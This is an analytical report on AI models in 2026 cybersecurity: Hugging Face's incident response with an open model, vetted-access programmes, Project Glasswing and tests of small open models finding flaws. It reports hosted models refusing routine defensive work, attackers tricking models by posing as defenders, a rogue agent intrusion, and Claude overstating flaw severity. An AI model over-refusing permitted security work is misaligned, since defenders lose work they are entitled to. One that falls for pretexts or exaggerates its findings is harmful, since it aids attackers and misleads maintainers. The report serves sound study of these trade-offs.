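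Providers have reason to be suspicious of cybersecurity requests. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent AI-assisted breaches had persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defensive work. Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, and OpenAI had built protections into GPT-5.6 Sol to block cyber work.

Anthropic also had a political reason to be strict. The government's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed reports that users could get around Fable's cyber safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). The attack began only eight days after Anthropic could offer the two models again. A company that has just lost its best products over a weak safeguard would probably rather refuse too many requests than too few.

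Others besides Hugging Face have run into these refusals. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* opens with a letter whose writer asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of his team's own open-source project. One stopped early and the other proposed handing the work to a less capable model, so the team switched models. The team was looking for weaknesses before anyone attacked the project. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reports another researcher's complaint that even a request for a code review set off Fable's safeguards.

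These cases show that the refusals also affected routine security work, but they are only anecdotes. Few companies have published accounts of using an open model in a live incident, and those that have probably had good results. A company that had no trouble investigating a break-in with a hosted model has little reason to write about it.

David Sacks concluded from the incident that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. But GLM-5.2 did not solve the problem of telling defenders from attackers, and it would presumably have done the same work for the intruder. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, made the more careful argument to CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. This is persuasive when the attacker's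 model is about as good as the defender's, but less so when the safeguards are on a much stronger model that attackers cannot otherwise use.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was passing its feedback to the providers. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on X that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". His business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before the attack. The refusals came from particular products in July 2026, and readers can accept the company's account of them without accepting his remedy.

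### Keeping the evidence inside the company

An investigator who sends an attack log to a hosted model may also be sending working passwords to another company. Hugging Face says it ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, so no attacker data and none of the credentials in the log left its environment. This can only be true of its work with GLM-5.2, because its earlier requests to hosted models had to contain real attack commands, and the providers must have received those requests to block them.

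For other organisations, this benefit could matter more than avoiding the refusals. A law firm's logs, for instance, may contain the titles of confidential files. A provider can agree by contract to delete the data it receives, but the customer has to negotiate that contract before an emergency and then trust the provider to honour it.

The July attack also shows a more unusual reason to keep evidence in-house. For the first week, Hugging Face did not know whose models were behind it. If it had used OpenAI's service for the analysis, it would have sent the evidence to the company responsible. Nothing suggests OpenAI would have misused the evidence, but a victim may reasonably want to establish the facts without depending on a possible suspect.

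A company with its own copy of the model also keeps access to it throughout an investigation. Delangue told Forlini that a company in the middle of an incident can't have its account flagged. Governments can interrupt access too, as the June order did. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse that order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

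### What it takes to run GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on an ordinary computer. vLLM's set-up guide, *GLM-5.2*, lists about 743 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), while the *GLM-5.2-FP8* model card lists 753 billion. The model uses only 39 billion of them at each step, which saves computation but not memory, because the next step may need any of the others.

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters times the size of each one. A developer can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality. The table uses the larger parameter count and 141 gigabytes of memory per Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip.

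| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights alone | Fewest H200 chips that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 GB | 11 |
| 8 | 753 GB | 6 |
| 4 | 377 GB | 3 |

These figures are minimums because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, which matters for a log of 17,000 events, and because compressed versions usually keep some parts at higher precision. The standard set-up in vLLM's guide runs the 8-bit version on eight H200s, which leaves about 375 gigabytes after the model's weights are loaded. Hugging Face used a 4-bit version prepared by Nvidia.

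Cost depends mostly on whether a company has to own the hardware or can rent it. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour (rates vary), eight chips cost $32 an hour. Five days of emergency use would cost $3,840, which a small business could pay. Keeping the chips ready all year would cost about $280,000, which it probably couldn't. Fireworks AI offers the model on dedicated rented chips (*GLM 5.2 FP8*, 2026), so a customer doesn't have to install it. But the customer then has to send the log to an outside company again, which gives up part of the benefit of running the model itself.

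Cheaper setups may be possible. Under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a small business could manage with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop machines, with enough room for this kind of analysis. Four of these machines have 512 gigabytes of memory in total, so a 4-bit version of the model could fit, though it would run much more slowly than on data-centre chips. Neither reader reported testing a model on a real log.

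Finding staff to run an open model is harder than renting the chips. They have to set up the model on machines that the intruder has not reached, write the program that feeds it the log, and check its answers against the evidence, because a single stolen password that the model overlooks leaves the intruder a way back in. Hugging Face employs people who work with such models every day, had teams responding around the clock, and also brought in outside forensic specialists. It was about as well prepared to use an open model as any company of its size could be, but it still started with hosted ones.

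Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This is practical for a bank, but a town council with two people in its IT department would do better to hire a security firm that keeps such a model ready for all its clients. The firm would still benefit from open weights, because it could work inside a client's network without asking a provider's permission, but the council would be relying on a specialist rather than on its own copy of the model.

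### Would vetted access have worked as well?

A company can also avoid refusals by proving in advance that it is a defender. The two main American providers had programmes for this before July. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Individuals verified their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work, according to daily.dev's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. In April OpenAI expanded the programme and offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defence, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Approved members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program faced fewer limits when they used Claude for security work.

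Hugging Face was apparently not in OpenAI's programme at the time, since OpenAI announced on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, that it had brought the company in. It is less clear whether Hugging Face had applied to Anthropic's programme. Hugging Face does not mention that programme in its disclosure, and the refusals suggest that it was not a member, although a member with "fewer limits" could still have been refused.

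If Hugging Face had already been approved for vetted access, a hosted model would probably have done most of the analysis. The analysis might have been better if the provider had offered vetted users a stronger model than GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face would not have needed eight chips or anyone to set them up. That could make vetted access the better choice for the town council's security firm. But the credentials would still have left the company, and Hugging Face would still have been exposed to an order like the one in June. Applying also takes time, and a provider that receives an application during an attack has good reason to wonder who sent it, so vetted access, like open weights, works better for companies that prepare in advance.

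After the incident, OpenAI encouraged other defenders to apply for trusted access, which keeps the ordinary safeguards in place but exempts more people from them. When CNA reported on 22 July, Anthropic had not responded to a question about whether its safeguards were hindering security work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, argued in the same report that providers should replace uniform refusals with access that depends on who the customer is. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In doing so, he implicitly acknowledged that free weights are of limited use to defenders who lack the hardware to run them.

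Hugging Face can now test the alternative, because it has the log, a working copy of GLM-5.2 and access to OpenAI's programme. It could give GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's model the same events and compare how many stolen credentials each finds, how many it reports wrongly, how often it refuses and how long staff take to check its work. The comparison would show how much the open model added beyond what an approved customer could already get.

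## Project Glasswing: giving a strong model to selected defenders first

Anthropic had already launched Project Glasswing, a much more selective form of vetted access, on 7 April 2026. It gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations and withheld it from the public. The project is the clearest test so far of concentrated defence, in which a few organisations with privileged access to the strongest models protect software that everyone uses.

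### The plan and the partners

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, and it had no safeguards strong enough to stop the public from misusing the model. It therefore tried to create a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders can use a capability before it becomes widely available. These defenders would use the time to find and fix flaws in their own code, leaving fewer for attackers who later got a similar model.

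This works only if different models tend to find the same flaws. If every model found different ones, repairing a thousand would hardly slow an attacker down. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) later supported this assumption, reporting that separate finders are increasingly discovering the same flaws. But this also means attackers are more likely to find any flaw that Anthropic has found and nobody has repaired.

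Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, including Cloudflare, Cisco and large financial institutions. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that these organisations use, so Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it announced another $35 million in Claude credits. The credits can pay for scanning code and drafting repairs, but not for the time volunteers spend reviewing those repairs.

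### What the partners found

In the first month, partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, and its staff thought the model had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla was well placed to benefit because it controls the code, employs people to fix it and can send updates directly to users.

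By July, partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scanning had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the partner figures came from only 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches had been released. That is about one patch for every fourteen flaws, although a single patch can fix several.

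Anthropic believes that the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. The 33 organisations that kept count and replied are about a sixth of the membership, so scaling up their total would give a similar figure. But they may also be the ones that used the model most, in which case that figure would be too high.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Anthropic publishes more detail about its open-source scan, enough to show where the work slows down. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, and set up a fake bank site that customers could not tell from the real one.

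Finding such a flaw is only the first step. Under Anthropic's usual procedure, a reviewer reproduces it, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and sends the maintainers a private report. The maintainers then have to write a fix, test it and release a new version. wolfSSL's maintainers have done this, but device makers still have to build the new version into their products, and owners have to install it. A router whose manufacturer has gone out of business may never get the fix.

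The first column of figures below combines Anthropic's May report with the dashboard count that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The second column comes from the dashboard's latest update (Anthropic, 2026). The last two rows are calculated from the other figures.

| Open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
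|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week between the two dates, while Anthropic reported about 150. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Some of those reports will turn out to be mistaken, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, so the real backlog is probably smaller.

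Verification was slow too. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws. They confirmed 94.2 per cent as real, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers after this review. Some of the other confirmed flaws were already known, and Anthropic and the firms had not had time to report others. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without outside review, some at the maintainers' request.

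In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and sends the results directly to its maintainers without reviewing them first, which leaves the review to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 that he had published, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is only one project, and security researchers have searched it for years, so a larger share of reports may be correct elsewhere. But volunteers still have to read the mistaken reports to find out that they are mistaken. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down.

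The same bottleneck limits distributed defence, where many independent organisations use tools they control. If a thousand volunteers scan wolfSSL with open models, its maintainers receive more reports, many of them duplicates, but have no more time to handle them. A central programme can at least agree a manageable pace with each project. Open models could help by checking reports and drafting repairs, but so can hosted ones, and someone who knows the code still has to approve the change.

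Organisations can fix flaws much faster in code they own. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sold publicly, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. A hospital could use an open model in the same way on software it wrote itself. For the rest of its software, it would have to wait for the supplier to fix flaws, whichever model it had.

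Once the supplier releases a patch, users need to install it quickly, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which researchers gave the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with twenty minutes of human attention. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned that security notices would arrive faster than companies' maintenance schedules could handle. If he is right, a successful programme could temporarily increase the danger for organisations that are slow to update.

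### How reliable the counts are

Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe its model is powerful and useful for defence. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier, an early critic, called the company's refusal to release details a big problem and rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Researchers have since tested whether small open models can find some of the same flaws.

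Anthropic keeps the details of unrepaired flaws secret because publishing them would help attackers. To let outsiders verify some of its findings later, it keeps a public ledger of cryptographic fingerprints, each a short code calculated from a report. Changing one word of the report would change the code, so when Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't altered them since recording the fingerprint. But only 7,349 findings had entries by November, and the ledger does not cover what partners found in their own products.

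The most detailed outside audit is VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability researcher Patrick Garrity. He found only 217 entries in the ledger marked as fixed, while the dashboard showed 629. Between early September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. Anthropic's notes don't explain the difference, so it is unclear whether repairs nearly stopped that autumn or continued at a moderate pace.

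Garrity also noticed that findings marked as duplicates had jumped from 2 to about 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a second copy of another Anthropic finding, so the jump does not support Garrity's interpretation that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic had found that many of the flaws it reported were duplicates of its own, and removed them from its totals. The repeated reports suggest that maintainers had to read about some flaws twice.

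Garrity's earlier audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, provides better evidence of outside rediscovery. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also describes a flaw in OpenSSL, another cryptography library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

The high confirmation rate should also be read with caution, because it includes real flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Claude also tends to overstate how serious a flaw is. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The early headline figure of 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software was Claude's own estimate.

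Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities he traced to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. But this figure can't show whether he is right, because attacks would be rare both if defenders repaired the flaws before attackers learned of them and if the flaws had never been much use to attackers.

### How long the head start lasted

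The answer depends on whose access matters. Among hosted models, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 by 12 June, about nine weeks after Glasswing began. This made the ability of a Mythos-class model widely available, though safeguards blocked much security work. OpenAI's test models began their attack on Hugging Face on 9 July, thirteen weeks after Glasswing began, so at least one rival had models that could carry out a serious intrusion by then, though it was not selling them in that form.

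The best candidate among open-weight models is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts the release at about 28 August, just under five months after Glasswing began. Fasano and colleagues accept that models with similar abilities "have now arrived".

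GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed about equally on one benchmark, which was based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second Anthropic test, which required the model to take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Two other leading open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

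Both tests measure how well a model builds attacks, which is only part of what Glasswing's partners used Mythos for. A model could match Mythos on both and still be worse at searching a large codebase for unknown flaws. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, had an interest in showing that an open rival was dangerous.

Independent estimates of the usual lag give a similar but wider range. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to have similar cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Four to seven months from April is early August to early November,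 so GLM-5.3 arrived towards the early end of that range. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months would put the date in October or November.

On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. One such model arrived in less than three months, but the zero scores of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek suggest that it would still be some time before many companies had one.

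Most partners also had less than the full head start of nearly five months, because three-quarters of them joined in June. If one of them found a flaw in someone else's software on 2 June, the usual 90-day repair deadline fell on 31 August, a few days after GLM-5.3's weights were due. In early September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches from its open-source scan. By that measure, most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known repair when attackers got a comparable open model.

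Anthropic has since shortened its disclosure deadlines. From January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days to deal with serious flaws and 45 days for others before it publishes details. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Google's Project Zero, which also searches for flaws, will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

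A shorter disclosure deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But volunteers still have no more hours to repair the flaw, and if it is published before they do, attackers who had not found it learn where to look.

### Who is left out

About 200 organisations had joined by summer, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect almost inevitably excludes a district hospital. It also favours countries with large software companies and infrastructure operators.

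The best reply is that people can benefit from a repair without access to the model. Anthropic's list of published vulnerabilities includes a serious flaw in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their data. A ministry can install the repaired version without knowing about Glasswing. If a small hospital and a large bank use the same web server software, one repair can protect both.

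Repairs to shared software do not, however, help with a program that a hospital's former IT manager wrote ten years ago, or with a database that somebody left open to the internet by mistake. An open model would let the hospital look for these problems itself, if it had somebody to run the model and act on the results. The hospital could also hire a security firm with vetted access, or use a product that runs Mythos and returns only a suggested patch or a warning. Anthropic began to offer this kind of indirect access in August. Users of such a product get much of the defensive benefit but cannot ask the model to write an attack.

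In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and admitted more defenders directly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and analysing malware. Smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws may qualify.
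- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individual researchers cannot apply.
- Specialized Access is for a small group of organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar infrastructure. Existing Glasswing members move to this level.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber was open to individuals from the start, so a lone maintainer could apply for fewer restrictions months before Anthropic offered such people a Mythos-class model. But OpenAI gave its approved users an adapted version of an existing model in April, while Anthropic gave a much smaller group a model the public could not use at all. By late summer, both companies required organisations to register for their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

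### Depending on the provider

Glasswing partners depend on both Anthropic and the American government for access. Anthropic decides who may use the model, for what, and for how long. The June order cut off access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic now reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the government. A company that tests power grids in Brazil might reasonably hesitate to rely for its defences on a model that the American government can help to withhold.

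In return, the provider can watch for misuse and cut off an account, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. It can also give users different levels of access. Anthropic tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt simulated multi-stage attacks, 50 times at each level. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded. Someone who stole a Defense Access account would therefore still face most of the restrictions, though the four successes show that these don't stop every attack.

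To watch for misuse, Anthropic generally has to keep data about what its customers do, which raises the same problem Hugging Face had with the passwords in its log. Organisations that already had permission to use certain models without data retention can continue to do so for now. Anthropic has also promised to let eligible companies store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Smaller organisations may find the application process a bigger obstacle. Anthropic aims to answer requests for Defense Access within a few days, which is quick enough for a maintainer planning a security review but not for a company under attack.

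## Can small open models find the same software flaws?

A maintainer waiting for Anthropic to approve an application could download a small open model and start looking for flaws the same day. Whether that would work matters to both sides of the dispute about release. If small open models can do what Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview for, Anthropic did little to hinder attackers or other defenders by withholding it, because both can download the small models. If they can't, Anthropic kept a valuable tool from criminals, but also from the hospitals and volunteers outside Glasswing.

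People who argue about this often have different tasks in mind. Recognising a flaw means seeing what is wrong with code that somebody has already picked out. Finding a flaw unaided means searching a whole program, nearly all of it sound, and producing a report worth a maintainer's time. Using a flaw means turning it into a working attack. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the others, and most early evidence about open models concerned recognition.

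### AISLE's test of eight models

Anthropic publicised a few of Mythos's discoveries when it announced the model on 7 April. Within two days, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could recover a good part of the same analysis. Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. He is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which builds and offers such a system for finding and repairing flaws.

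Fort's main test used a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of the operating system FreeBSD. The server copied incoming data into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. Fort extracted the function (a named block of code) that contained the mistake. He told each model what the function was for and that the length of the data came from the network, then asked whether the code had security problems. The models had no tools and could not run code. All eight found the flaw. Six were open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b from OpenAI, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. The other two were Google's hosted Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Codestral 2508, a coding model from Mistral. GPT-OSS-20b, the smallest, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at each step.

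A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, was much harder to spot. To see it, a model has to reason about counters that return to zero after passing their maximum, like the mileage counter in an old car. Fort told the models to consider this, but only GPT-OSS-120b gave the full explanation, and Kimi K2 gave part of it. Qwen3 32B answered that the code was robust.

A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort gave both versions to the models three times each and published the results on 9 April. Six models have a complete set of runs:

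| Model | Flagged the flawed FreeBSD code | Judged the repaired code safe | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

Together the six models flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. On an equal mix of the two, 60 per cent of their warnings would be correct, compared with 50 per cent if they flagged everything. The eight-out-of-eight result is therefore much weaker evidence of these models' ability to find flaws than it seemed. Fort suspects that the perfect detection is partly due to his question, which invited the models to look for problems.

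The rankings also changed from test to test. Fort gave more than 25 models a short, harmless piece of code that looks like a textbook security hole. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm on the repaired code every time, correctly judged this code harmless. GPT-OSS-120b got it wrong, as did most of the Claude and GPT models he tried. However, he first ran this test in May 2025, and newer Claude models pass it.

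### What false alarms cost

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A tool that catches all ten but also flags two-thirds of the other functions, as the six models did with the repaired one, would produce 6,660 false alarms. A maintainer who needs half an hour to check each report would spend about two years of full-time work finding the ten flaws.

The table compares that tool with two others, all invented.

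| Tool | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Hours of checking | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every flaw, flags two-thirds of sound code | 10 | 6,660 | 3,335 | 334 |
| Catches every flaw, flags 1% of sound code | 10 | 100 | 55 | 5.5 |
| Catches seven flaws in ten, flags 0.1% of sound code | 7 | 10 | 8.5 | 1.2 |

The two-thirds false-alarm rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because a repaired function looks almost exactly like the flawed one. But even the tool that flags only 1 per cent of sound code raises ten false alarms for every real flaw it finds, because there is so much sound code. A volunteer with one free evening a week might reasonably prefer the tool that misses three flaws. Fort himself blames false alarms like these for the end of curl's programme of rewards for reporting flaws.

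False alarms waste attackers' time too, but an attacker can stop after finding one useful flaw, while a maintainer who stops checking reports may miss an important one.

### From one function to a whole program

The main objection to AISLE's test was that Fort had given the models the relevant code. Becker and Martin (2026), in *You Don’t Need Mythos. You Need a System*, called recognizing a flaw the easiest step. They say the hard parts are choosing which of 10,000 files to examine and then telling a real flaw from the hundreds of theoretical weaknesses that a model will also flag. They noted that a model that flags everything will look excellent on any single flawed function. Becker and Martin work for Theori, which sells a rival scanner, Xint Code. It found the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws without anyone selecting the functions, though staff pointed it at the right part of each system.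 The scanner used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so its results provide no evidence about open models.

Fort had already accepted much of this, calling his results an upper bound on what the models would do in an unguided scan. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the guidance had helped. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning products, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, eight times per model, and simply asked them to find the vulnerability. None gave a fully correct account of either flaw, though a few came close. All five did better when Semgrep narrowed the task to the right function, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the OpenBSD flaw every time.

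Three of the five models Semgrep tested were leading hosted models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their failure suggests that the plain request was at least as much of a problem as the choice of model. Qwen 3.6-plus, one of the two models Semgrep counted as open-source, did better than all three on the whole OpenBSD file.

Fort responded by building a better harness, the program around a model that controls what code it sees, which tools it has and what happens to its answers. *System Over Model* describes this harness, a free scanner called nano-analyzer that passes every file in a program through the same steps. A cheap model first writes a short briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it, then uses this briefing to look for flaws. It reviews each suspected flaw sceptically several times and can search the rest of the program for evidence. A last review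 determines whether to keep the report.

With the scanner, models had to find the FreeBSD flaw in a file of 1,653 lines. GPT-OSS-120b found it in all three runs and raised no false alarms in three runs on the repaired version. GPT-OSS-20b also stopped raising false alarms on the repaired code, but it now missed the real flaw once, and Qwen3 32B missed it twice. Like the third tool in the table, the sceptical review reduced false alarms but also lowered detection.

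Fort then scanned the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the scanner reviewed its own findings. He examined only the 30 to 40 that it ranked highest, with help from AI coding assistants, and a number of them were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, and the project was still assessing how serious it was. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

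This is the best evidence from AISLE that a weak model can find flaws unaided, but the model was GPT-5.4-nano, which OpenAI sells as a hosted service. Three open models also detected the 26-year-old error in most attempts, but Fort had given them the file that contained it. He doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 reports were wrong, so readers can't calculate the scan's false-alarm rate. He also concedes that the free scanner would probably miss many of the flaws AISLE's own system has found in OpenSSL, though a company in AISLE's business has no reason to hide that limitation.

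### Repeating the scan with open models

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B, both of which fit on a single consumer graphics card. At first both models seemed to miss the known flaw. Gemma described a safety check that the code did not contain, while GPT-OSS-20b identified the flaw but failed to confirm it in two of three reviews. When clearbluejar repeated the scan of that one file, Gemma caught the flaw all 17 times, and GPT-OSS-20b confirmed it in 11 of 14 repeated reviews. A single run therefore seems a poor guide to what a small model can do, and Fort's three-run tests should be read with caution for the same reason.

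The false alarms were a bigger problem than the misses. Gemma's first scan ended with 30 supposedly valid reports, but when clearbluejar checked them against the code, only one described a real defect. Outside firms confirmed more than nine in ten of the Mythos open-source findings that they reviewed. The two figures come from different code and different procedures, but the gap is too large for those differences alone to explain.

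An extra step helped a great deal. The same model now had to trace each suspected flaw back to a point where an outsider could reach it, and reject the report if it couldn't. This cut Gemma's 30 reports to five and GPT-OSS-20b's 21 to four, and it kept the known flaw in each of five separate trials with Gemma's findings. All the experiments together cost about $12. (The author teaches a paid course on building such tools, and chose the 50 files knowing that they contained the flaw.)

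One famous flaw is also a narrow basis for judging a model. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 published flaws in eight projects, giving each model up to seven files to examine but no description of what was wrong. After four attempts, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash had found 62 of the flaws, while the best small hosted model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had found 65. GPT-OSS-120b found 52 and GPT-OSS-20b found 40. The median model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript, which is used for web applications, but only 31 per cent of those in C, which is used for OpenSSL and much other basic infrastructure. Every model missed the same nine of the 45 C flaws.

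AISLE employees also wrote this paper, and AISLE's AI system had discovered all 95 flaws. The collection therefore leaves out flaws that system misses, and similar models may miss them too. Every task also contained a real flaw, so a reviewer had to read only three or four reports for each one rediscovered. In a real project, where most files contain no flaws, a reviewer would have to read far more.

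### Flaws that nobody had published

Unreported flaws make a better test than published ones, which a model may have read about during training. Niels Provos, who built the free harness IronCurtain, described one such search on APNIC's blog in August. With the open-weight GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the model that Hugging Face used, his harness found an unreported flaw that had been in a widely used software library for eighteen years. Nobody steered the search. Provos then switched to Claude Opus 4.7 to assess how serious the flaw was, because he considered it stronger for that kind of analysis.

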